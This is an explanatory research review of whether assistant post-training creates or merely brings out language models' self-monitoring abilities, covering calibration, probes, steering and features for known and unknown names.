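# Whether assistant post-training creates a language model's self-monitoring abilities or unlocks existing ones

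## The two hypotheses and how to tell them apart

Developers train the large language models behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two steps. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues any text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. A tuned model is one that has gone through some or all of post-training, such as an "instruct" or "chat" model.

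Tuned models can monitor themselves to varying degrees. Self-monitoring means any use of information about the model's own knowledge, outputs or internal states, whether or not the model reports that information. Examples include estimating the chance that an answer is right and recognizing text the model wrote.

Researchers disagree about where self-monitoring abilities come from. The elicitation hypothesis is that the base model already has them and post-training only brings them out. The acquisition hypothesis is that post-training builds a computation the base model lacked. Post-training could also hide or damage an ability the base model had. The answer may differ from one ability to another. The most obvious evidence, a base model failing where its tuned version succeeds, fits both hypotheses equally well.

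### How a base model becomes an assistant

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and more than a hundred in the largest. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token position. The activations at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the answer comes from the last position after the final layer. This means that when a prompt gives a text and then asks about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions that follow the text, as Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread*.

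Training changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer computes its activations. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in training. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable. This procedure doesn't require the model to answer questions. A base model given only a question may repeat it, make up further questions or add background, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*.

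Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Barolo (2026) notes in *From Tokens to Agents* that the objective is still next-token prediction and only the data differ, with about 13,000 human-written demonstrations for the early InstructGPT and often millions of examples now. In preference training, which comes next, people or other models compare answers to the same prompt. The developer then either trains a reward model on those comparisons and applies reinforcement learning, or uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly to favour the better of two answers. Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, mostly in mathematics and code.

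Post-training signals are an imperfect way to teach self-monitoring. A demonstration of "I don't know" teaches the model the wording, but its writer could not see whether the model knew the answer.

Researchers who have a model's weights can read its activations and also change them. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they contain some information. For example, researchers might record the activations after each of 2,000 quiz questions, label each question by whether the model got it right, train the probe on half of them and test it on the rest. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. The vector is often the average activations in one condition minus the average in another.

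### The superficial alignment hypothesis

This debate grew out of a broader one about what post-training does. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 curated prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. This is an impressive result for 1,000 examples, but it measures which answers people like.

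To get more direct evidence, Lin and colleagues had a tuned model write answers and checked how highly the base model ranked each token in the same place. Across 1,000 examples, the base model's top choice matched the tuned model's token 77.7% of the time, and the tuned model's token was in the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three, and these were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank". They also found that a system prompt and three well-styled examples could make a strong base model about as good an assistant as some tuned ones, without changing its weights.

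At each position in the token comparison, the base model's context included the tuned model's own words, so the test measures whether a base model can continue an assistant's answer, which is easier than starting one. This limitation is serious for self-monitoring, because the whole judgement may be a single "yes" or "no". The tokens that shifted most included "cannot" and "sorry", which models use when declining to answer.

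Later work is divided. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that performance after fine-tuning keeps rising as a power law in the number of examples. In mathematics and multi-step question answering, a handful of examples was enough to teach the style, but performance stayed well below what more examples could achieve. The paper called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". In support of the hypothesis, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects evidence that SFT changes how confidently a model responds more than where it stores facts, and that teaching a model new facts at this stage makes it fabricate more.

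Part of the disagreement was over what the superficial alignment hypothesis meant. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model's weights and reaches a chosen score. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that pretrained weights make short programs sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones. On grade-school mathematics, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter base model Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The unmodified base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. But the 7-billion-parameter version needed about 5 million bits to reach the best attainable score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference, though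 post-training had included training data for this task, which may explain part of the drop in the length needed.

On this account, pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to elicit. That is a reasonable view of arithmetic and translation. It is much less clear whether it applies to self-monitoring, because pretraining text contains plenty of worked arithmetic but no reports on the activations of the model being trained.

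### What would count as a new ability

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish the two using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can produce in practice under finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviours already in this set more likely, and creation if it enlarges the set. Neither a better score nor the name of the training method is enough to tell which happened.

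Their mathematics shows how large an effect elicitation can have. Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The best distribution under that penalty is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β),

where p₀ is the base model's probability of reply y to prompt x, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model replies "I'm not sure" once in 1,000 attempts and guesses the rest of the time. If the unsure reply earns one more unit of reward and β is 0.1, its log-odds go up by 10, and the model now gives it 96% of the time. By this definition nothing new has come into being.

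For self-monitoring, though, the definition is too broad. A base model that says "I'm not sure" at random has that sentence well within its accessible support but has no self-monitoring ability. To have the ability, it must say the sentence when it would otherwise have been wrong, and not when it would have been right. The formula also treats each prompt separately and relies on the reward to identify the right reply. On a new question there is no reward, so the model has to identify the right reply itself.

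The debate over whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability runs into the same problem. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews this debate. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models often catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions if they get enough attempts per problem, which suggests that training elicits existing ability. Yuan and colleagues trained models on functions f and g separately, held back the combination f(g(x)), and found that reinforcement learning could teach it. Qu concludes that the answer depends on the state of the base model. If whole solutions already appear in its samples, training amplifies them. If it has the component skills but never combines them, it needs to learn to do so. If it lacks the component skills, it needs to acquire them. Qu also warns that counting successes over many attempts works badly when there are few possible answers,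 because some attempts will be right by chance. This is a problem for most self-monitoring questions, which have only two possible answers.

To be usable, the elicitation hypothesis has to be that, with the weights unchanged, some prompt or context makes the base model's answers track what is being monitored in cases where the prompt doesn't reveal the answer. The acquisition hypothesis is that no such context exists, because the weights lack a computation the task needs. Nobody can try every context, so the evidence for acquisition rests partly on failed searches. It is easier to show that post-training damaged an ability. In that case, the base model's answers track what is being monitored, and the tuned model's answers track it less well under equally good prompting.

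### Signal, readout and default answer

"The ability" is still too coarse a term. To answer the question "Is your last answer correct?" accurately, a model needs a signal, meaning activations that differ between right and wrong answers, and a readout, meaning a computation that carries that difference into its reply. It also has a default answer, which it leans towards whatever the evidence. Laubrock describes the signal and the readout as lenses in series, one that encodes the material and one that reads the encoding out.

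"Unlocking" an ability means something different for each part. If the signal and readout both work but the model nearly always outputs "yes, correct", post-training only has to shift that default, which is elicitation in the fullest sense. If the signal exists but isn't connected to the reply, post-training has to build or repair the connection. This report counts that as acquiring a readout, because the connection is a new computation, unless a prompt alone can get the base model to make it. People who stress that the information was already there will call this case elicitation too. If there is no signal, post-training has to create one, so "unlocking" does not apply.

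Post-training can also harm self-monitoring in the same ways. It can hide an intact ability behind a new default behavior, break the readout, or erase the signal.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates the default answer from the rest. Suppose researchers sometimes plant something in a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. A hit is a "yes" when something is there; a false alarm is a "yes" when nothing is. With H and F for the two rates, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

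d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the answers separate the two kinds of case. The criterion, c, measures the model's default answer, and a value above zero means the model leans towards "no". For the invented models below, something is present in half of the trials.

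| Model | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, base | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| A, tuned | 20% | 9% | 55.5% | 0.50 | 1.09 |
| B, base | 40% | 42% | 49% | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| B, tuned | 11% | 1% | 55% | 1.10 | 1.78 |

Post-training left Model A's sensitivity unchanged but made it less likely to say yes. Its hit rate therefore fell from 60% to 20%, which could be mistaken for a loss of ability. Model B also says yes far less often after tuning, but its sensitivity rose from zero to about 1.1. Comparing the tuned models' accuracy would not reveal this difference, because their scores are only half a point apart.

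Dong and colleagues report two real models that behave like this. They had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a software tool, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples.

A clearly negative d' means the model says yes more often when the thing is absent than when it is present. Laubrock points out that no default answer can produce this. The readout must therefore be using the signal backwards.

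d' is unstable when hit or false-alarm rates are near 0% or 100%. If model B's 1% false-alarm rate came from one false alarm in 100 trials, a second would lower d' from 1.1 to 0.83, and none would make it infinite, so researchers apply corrections. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which hit rates were so close to 100% that only the false-alarm rate affected d', which could then no longer distinguish a sensitive model from a cautious one.

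### The tests and how they mislead

Five kinds of test recur in the research on self-monitoring. The table gives the result to expect from each if a hypothesis is right.

| Test | Elicitation | Acquisition | Hiding or damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt the base model | Some prompt gives d' above zero | No prompt does | The base model beats the tuned one |
| Probe the base model | The signal is there | The signal is missing, or there and unused | The signal is there; tuning weakens it or leaves it unused |
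| Move directions or activations between checkpoints | The tuned model's direction works in the base model too | It has little effect in the base model | Base-model activations restore the ability in the tuned model |
| Test each training stage | The ability precedes post-training | It appears at a particular stage | It drops at a particular stage |
| Train very little | A few examples suffice | It takes many relevant examples | A few examples bring it back |

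Prompting the base model takes the least effort of any test, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. A base model may fail because it does not treat the prompt as a question, so researchers add a dialogue format or worked examples. However, worked examples can show the model how to do the task, and someone who tries fifty prompts and reports the best will find some sensitivity by luck. Even if every prompt fails, the model may still have an ability that it rarely shows.

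In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of probes to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued what they could extract from activations. They urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information. An old worry is that the probe learned the task from its own training labels, so researchers usually train the same probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. A negative result is also weak evidence. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), it shows only that a linear probe could not find the property where researchers looked.

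A successful probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 classified which capabilities a query calls for, getting all three parts of the label right 94.02% of the time, compared with 68.04% for the model's own answers. The model seems to have information that its answers don't fully reflect, although the probe had a training set and the model had four examples in its prompt. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work of this kind in which a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the information mattered to the task.

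Researchers can get stronger causal evidence by transferring directions, activations or layers between checkpoints. They can steer the base model with a direction taken from the tuned model, replace one model's activations at chosen positions with the other's (activation patching), or join the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another (model stitching). A null result may mean only that the two checkpoints encode the same thing along different directions. An intervention can also appear to work only because it makes the model more likely to answer "yes". Dong and colleagues found that steering models towards acting shifted the criterion but did not significantly change sensitivity, whereas training on correct labels raised sensitivity. Steering experiments therefore need trials in which there is nothing to detect.

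Stage-by-stage testing depends on developers publishing their intermediate checkpoints, and few do. Each stage differs from the last in its data as well as its method, so an improvement in self-monitoring at the DPO stage may come mostly from the data. The starting point is also unclear, because many base models have already gone through mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on curated and task-focused text.

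Enough training can teach a model almost anything, so the test depends on how little training is enough. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure how much information a model absorbs from training. For each training example, take the model's loss just before it trains on that example, subtract the finished model's loss on fresh data, and add up the differences. A model that guesses at random has a loss of one bit per yes-or-no label. If its loss falls to 0.2 bits after 20 examples, it has absorbed about 16 bits; if that takes 5,000 examples, it has absorbed about 4,000. The two cases can look identical before training. Some of the early drop in loss may come from learning the answer format, which the paper separates from learning the ability. A low total does not prove that the computation already existed,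 because a model can also quickly learn a simple rule that uses existing signals.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's current performance can be a poor guide to how well it could do after further training. Two checkpoints of the open model OLMo both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic, but after the same reinforcement learning, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. The paper also tested random rewards, which could not teach the model which answers were right. One checkpoint from early in mid-training still went from 13.5% to 80% in its best run. The average gain over the 16 runs in that condition was only 4.5 points, so a single failed run of this kind would be very weak evidence about what the model could do.

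## Calibration: base models have it and assistant training often damages it

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Base models tend to be better calibrated than their tuned versions, the reverse of the usual result. It is less clear whether calibration counts as self-monitoring, but if it does, then pretraining produces at least one self-monitoring ability and post-training often harms it.

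### How researchers measure calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The confidence can be the probability of an answer token, the share of repeated samples that agree, or a figure the model states in words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly on another. They also stress that calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer.

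The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin Bₘ by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 10 points |
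| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0 points |

Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

A model can have a low ECE without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The model in the table got 68 questions right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had given 68% confidence every time. Researchers measure separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and this model scores 0.65. If post-training raised its three confidence levels to 99%, 95% and 90% without changing any answers, ECE would rise from 0.08 to 0.28, but AUROC would stay at 0.65. AUROC therefore serves a similar purpose to d', and a change in ECE may reflect only a new default level of confidence.

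### Base models that grade their own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. It measured the probability each model gave to each letter on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a collection of varied tasks, and on several other tests, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

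Calibration depended heavily on the format. It was worse when the model had to write out an option in full. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, and even 20 worked examples did not fix this.

Picking the best of several options only requires comparing them, so the researchers also had the model judge one answer at a time. The model answered a question, then was given the question again with its own answer and chose between "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability it gave to "True". The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, mathematics word problems and code.

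With a fixed prompt containing six hand-written examples, the 52-billion-parameter model gave noticeably higher P(True) to right answers, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, almost every answer got more than 50%. With 20 examples from the same test, P(True) became reasonably well calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. This is good evidence for elicitation, because the model could already separate right answers from wrong ones, and a longer prompt corrected the probabilities without changing the weights.

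P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a forecast the model makes before proposing any answer. This forecast required training, so the researchers added a new output to the network for it and fine-tuned the whole model along with that output. To create the training data, they had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The table gives AUROC for the largest model.

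| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, passage completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Passage completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Code | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia partly carried over to other tasks, though calibration there was often bad. The forecasts also changed with information in the prompt. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, but rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

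The P(IK) result is weak evidence on whether training elicits an existing ability or creates a new one. Training could change every weight in the model, and the paper doesn't report the number of training steps. Training may have only connected an existing signal to the new output, or it may have built part of the signal too.

### Calibration over meanings

Token probabilities are a natural measure of confidence when the answer is a single letter, but they are harder to use on an open question, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, using simple text matching for most mathematics answers and another language model for the rest. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the model's answer is Paris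 and its confidence is 70%.

They ran more than 650 evaluations on base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two mathematical datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA (questions that had been hard for OpenAI's models). Every prompt contained five examples that showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought).

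Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Calibration error was not correlated with accuracy. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

With chain of thought, even base models were poorly calibrated in mathematics, becoming underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but often well under 100% of the samples gave that answer. Tuned models with chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

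### Why predicting text could produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues propose a mechanism by which base models could become calibrated over meanings without being trained for it. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. If a model is right on 60% of the questions where it gives its most likely answer a probability of 70%, its average loss on those questions is 0.696, counting only whether that answer is right. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so a miscalibrated model can still reduce its loss by adjusting its confidence.

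To collect that improvement, the model has to scale down every wording of its favourite answer together:

p′(z|x) ∝ p(z|x) · exp(τ(c) · 1[z is in the top group]).

p(z|x) is the probability of reply z to question x, c is the model's confidence in its top group of answers, and τ sets the size of the correction at each level of confidence. The term in square brackets is 1 for replies in the top group and 0 for the rest. In the example, τ(0.7) = −0.44 lowers the confidence from 70% to 60%.

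The argument then needs three claims, which have different levels of support:

1. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this form lowers its loss. The paper proves this for any model, any dataset and any way of grouping answers, and also proves a version for models that are nearly calibrated.
2. Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. This is an assumption. An earlier theorem about slightly larger networks trained to minimize loss gives it partial support.
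3. The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict which group its answer will fall into. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely overall it must adjust its probabilities from the very first token. The paper proves that a small circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities if it had running forecasts of where the answer was heading. That makes the correction easy to represent, but it doesn't prove that training would find it.

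Together these explain the pattern in the experiments. A model can often forecast a one-word answer but usually can't forecast the result of a long derivation, so the mechanism fails with chain of thought. Preference training and reinforcement learning use other losses, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration after them, although calibration is still possible.

To test the role of forecasting, the researchers trained five Qwen2.5 base models to immediately output their own distributions of answers to GSM8K questions in each of the three styles. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Where the forecasts were accurate, the original model was also well calibrated. This fits the theory, but there were only 15 data points. The poor forecasts came from chain of thought and from the smallest model answering in sentences, so some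 other difference between reasoning and answering directly could produce much the same correlation.

The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the pretraining data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on it, but they let the model see the answer options.

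### Which part of post-training does the damage

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model became less calibrated after post-training. Developers have mostly stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked reports on nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models.

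Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked whether the chat format was to blame. Tuned models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, while base models get plain text, so a simple comparison changes two things at once. They ran the tuned models both ways on MMLU and measured ECE:

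| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy rose at both steps. Most of the damage to calibration therefore comes from changes to the weights, not from the chat format. The amount of damage varies greatly between developers.

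Two studies that looked at separate stages of post-training reached different conclusions about which stage harms calibration. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on example instructions and responses. Calibration generally got worse with each pass through the data. The harm was greatest with Alpaca, a set of fairly uniform examples written by a GPT model, and smaller with more varied examples written by volunteers. Reinforcement learning afterwards did no significant further harm.

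Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the reinforcement learning stage, and their own fine-tuning experiments showed that LoRA protects calibration. This weakens their result as a defence of reinforcement learning, since they may have found only that a gentle form of it does little damage.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models: Mistral 7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the base and SFT models were both better calibrated. The SFT result is consistent with their theory, because SFT still minimizes cross-entropy.

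The two findings can both be true. Low loss on the fine-tuning examples implies calibration only on similar questions, and only if the model hasn't overfitted. Three passes over uniform synthetic data can easily cause overfitting. The studies also measured different things, token probabilities in one and agreement between sampled answers in the other. Each study used only one base model, so neither can show which training stage usually damages calibration most.

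### Whether the signal survives

A tuned model can be overconfident and still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues also tested an assistant that Anthropic had trained from their base models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its calibration looked very poor, which they attributed to reinforcement learning's tendency to concentrate probability on the behaviours that earn the most reward. Dividing the scores behind its probabilities by 2.5, a setting called the temperature, largely repaired its calibration on three tests.

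A temperature of 2.5 changes a 99% to 1% split between two options to 86% to 14%, without changing which option is more likely. The same temperature applies to every question, so it can't contain any information about which questions the model will get wrong. If the adjusted confidences range from low to high and accuracy rises with them, that information must already have been in the tuned model's own probabilities. Success with this adjustment is therefore decent evidence that the signal survived assistant training and still reached the output.

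*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) also reports a comparison in which fitting a temperature to labelled answers reduced ECE from 21.8% to 4.1%.

But a repaired ECE doesn't establish that the model separates right answers from wrong ones as well as it did before post-training. A model that has become worse at this can still be calibrated if its confidence is suitably modest. Comparing AUROC before and after post-training would test for this, but Kadavath and colleagues published only calibration curves for their assistant. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature couldn't undo.

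Changing the prompt can also restore some of the lost calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave tuned models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer either appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or came from the user. Average confidence was higher for the assistant's answers, by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 points when the model stated a percentage, and 26.8 points when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency.

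In the main experiment, each of the four options appeared in turn as the assistant's answer, so the model would not itself have chosen most of them. The models were responding to the label on the answer, and the effect is not evidence that they recognized their own work. Their judgements were also incoherent. Only one option could be right, but average confidence in the four added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the assistant gave them, and to between 135% and 243% when the user did.

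Models gave one group of wrong answers close to 0% confidence when the answers came from the user, but up to 60% when they came from the assistant. The weights were identical in both settings, so some of the signal about which answers are wrong is intact, and the assistant's role keeps it out of the reply. Attributing the answers to the user recovers only part of that signal, since confidence in right and wrong answers overlapped heavily overall. The test also relies on chat turns, which base models have not learned to use, so it can't show whether post-training created the bias.

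### Calibration as self-monitoring

A model can be calibrated without monitoring anything. Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on MMLU. All of them scored barely above chance, yet expected calibration error (ECE) fell steadily with size because the larger models were less confident. The researchers suggested that larger models might be more aware of their own capability, but a program that assigned 25% to every answer without reading the question would have been at least as well calibrated.

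The 2026 results include a similar case, the base version of Gemma 3 4B. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. If a model rates all four options in turn and gives each 25% confidence, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.1875. Gemma had an ECE of 0.021 and a Brier score of 0.188 on P(True), so it was very well calibrated but could hardly pick out the right option. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE, 0.027, but its Brier score of 0.099 shows that it could separate right options from wrong ones.

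A model's confidence may be informative only to an observer, while self-monitoring requires the model to use that information itself. Nakkiran and colleagues measure confidence by drawing 50 answers and counting how many agree. A single reply of "Paris" doesn't show whether the other 49 answers match it.

Their theory offers a reason to think that it does. The mechanism works where the model can forecast its own answers, and such a forecast is information about the model itself. The argument would be stronger if calibration required these forecasts.

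The proof shows only that the correction is easy for a model that already has forecasts, not that a model has forecasts whenever the correction is easy. The LoRA experiment also trained the models to report their forecasts, so it shows that a readout is easy to learn, but not that the base model already has one.

P(True) comes closer, because the model gives its confidence as its reply. But the model is judging whether an answer is true, which is a question about the world. Kadavath and colleagues note that their models had no way to tell text they had written from text someone else supplied, so P(True) may be ordinary fact-checking applied to the model's own answer.

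The answer distribution is also an imperfect measure of the model's uncertainty about a question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, point out that rewording a question can change the distribution considerably, even when the meaning stays the same. They found that spreading a fixed number of samples across several paraphrases predicted which answers were right better than taking them all from one wording. A model can still be calibrated on average, but its confidence on any one prompt partly reflects the phrasing.

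A direct test of self-knowledge is whether a model predicts its own successes better than another model's. Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, to estimate P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question. The models had the same design but different pretraining data, and the comparison used trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on questions only A got right and 40.8% on questions only B got right. Model B's average was 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on A's. Each model's average was only about 6 points higher on the questions it could answer, which suggests that P(IK) mostly tracks how hard a question is for models in general.

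They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B learned to predict its own results better than model A predicted them, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Both models predicted model A's results equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863.

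## Recognizing a known name and declining to answer about an unknown one

A base model completing a sentence about which sport an unknown person plays will usually name a sport, because that is the most likely next word. A chat model may instead reply that it has no record of the person. To do this well, it has to determine before answering whether it has learned about the name, as with the P(IK) forecasts. There is good evidence that models learn to recognize names in pretraining and to decline in post-training.

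### Features for known and unknown names in a base model

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied the base versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations at one position, x, as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands:

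x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ(x) · dⱼ.

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, aⱼ(x) is the strength of that direction in x, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and the number of directions in use, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any given text. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, will then correspond to one recognizable thing. The SAE is trained without labels, so it can't learn the task from them as a probe can. Researchers need labels only to choose among the learned features.

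They collected the names of more than 34,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs and had the models complete factual statements about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. They scored each feature by taking the share of known names that activated it and subtracting the share of unknown names that did. They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. To find a feature for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction and chose in the same way.

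The features that best distinguished known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. In the smaller model, one feature is active on the known names "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the unknown names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Google trained the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the base model's activations over pretraining text, so these features exist before any assistant training.

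### Steering the chat model with the base model's features

The researchers then added the same features to the chat model's activations while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases about lacking information. Without an added feature, the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined some of the questions. With the unknown-name feature added, it declined almost all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, although it had declined the same question without the feature.

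Any sufficiently strong steering might disrupt a model enough to make it decline, so the researchers also steered with 10 random features at the same layer and strength for comparison. They also edited the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This result is the most informative because it shows that the chat model normally depends on the feature.

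The pushes were large, about twice the length of the activation vector. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. It is also unclear how the feature leads to a refusal. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt. Adding the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was a known one. The feature may trigger the chat model's refusal directly, or the model may decline because the heads retrieved no facts about the name.

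The signal affects some kinds of answer much more than others. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering had only a slight effect.

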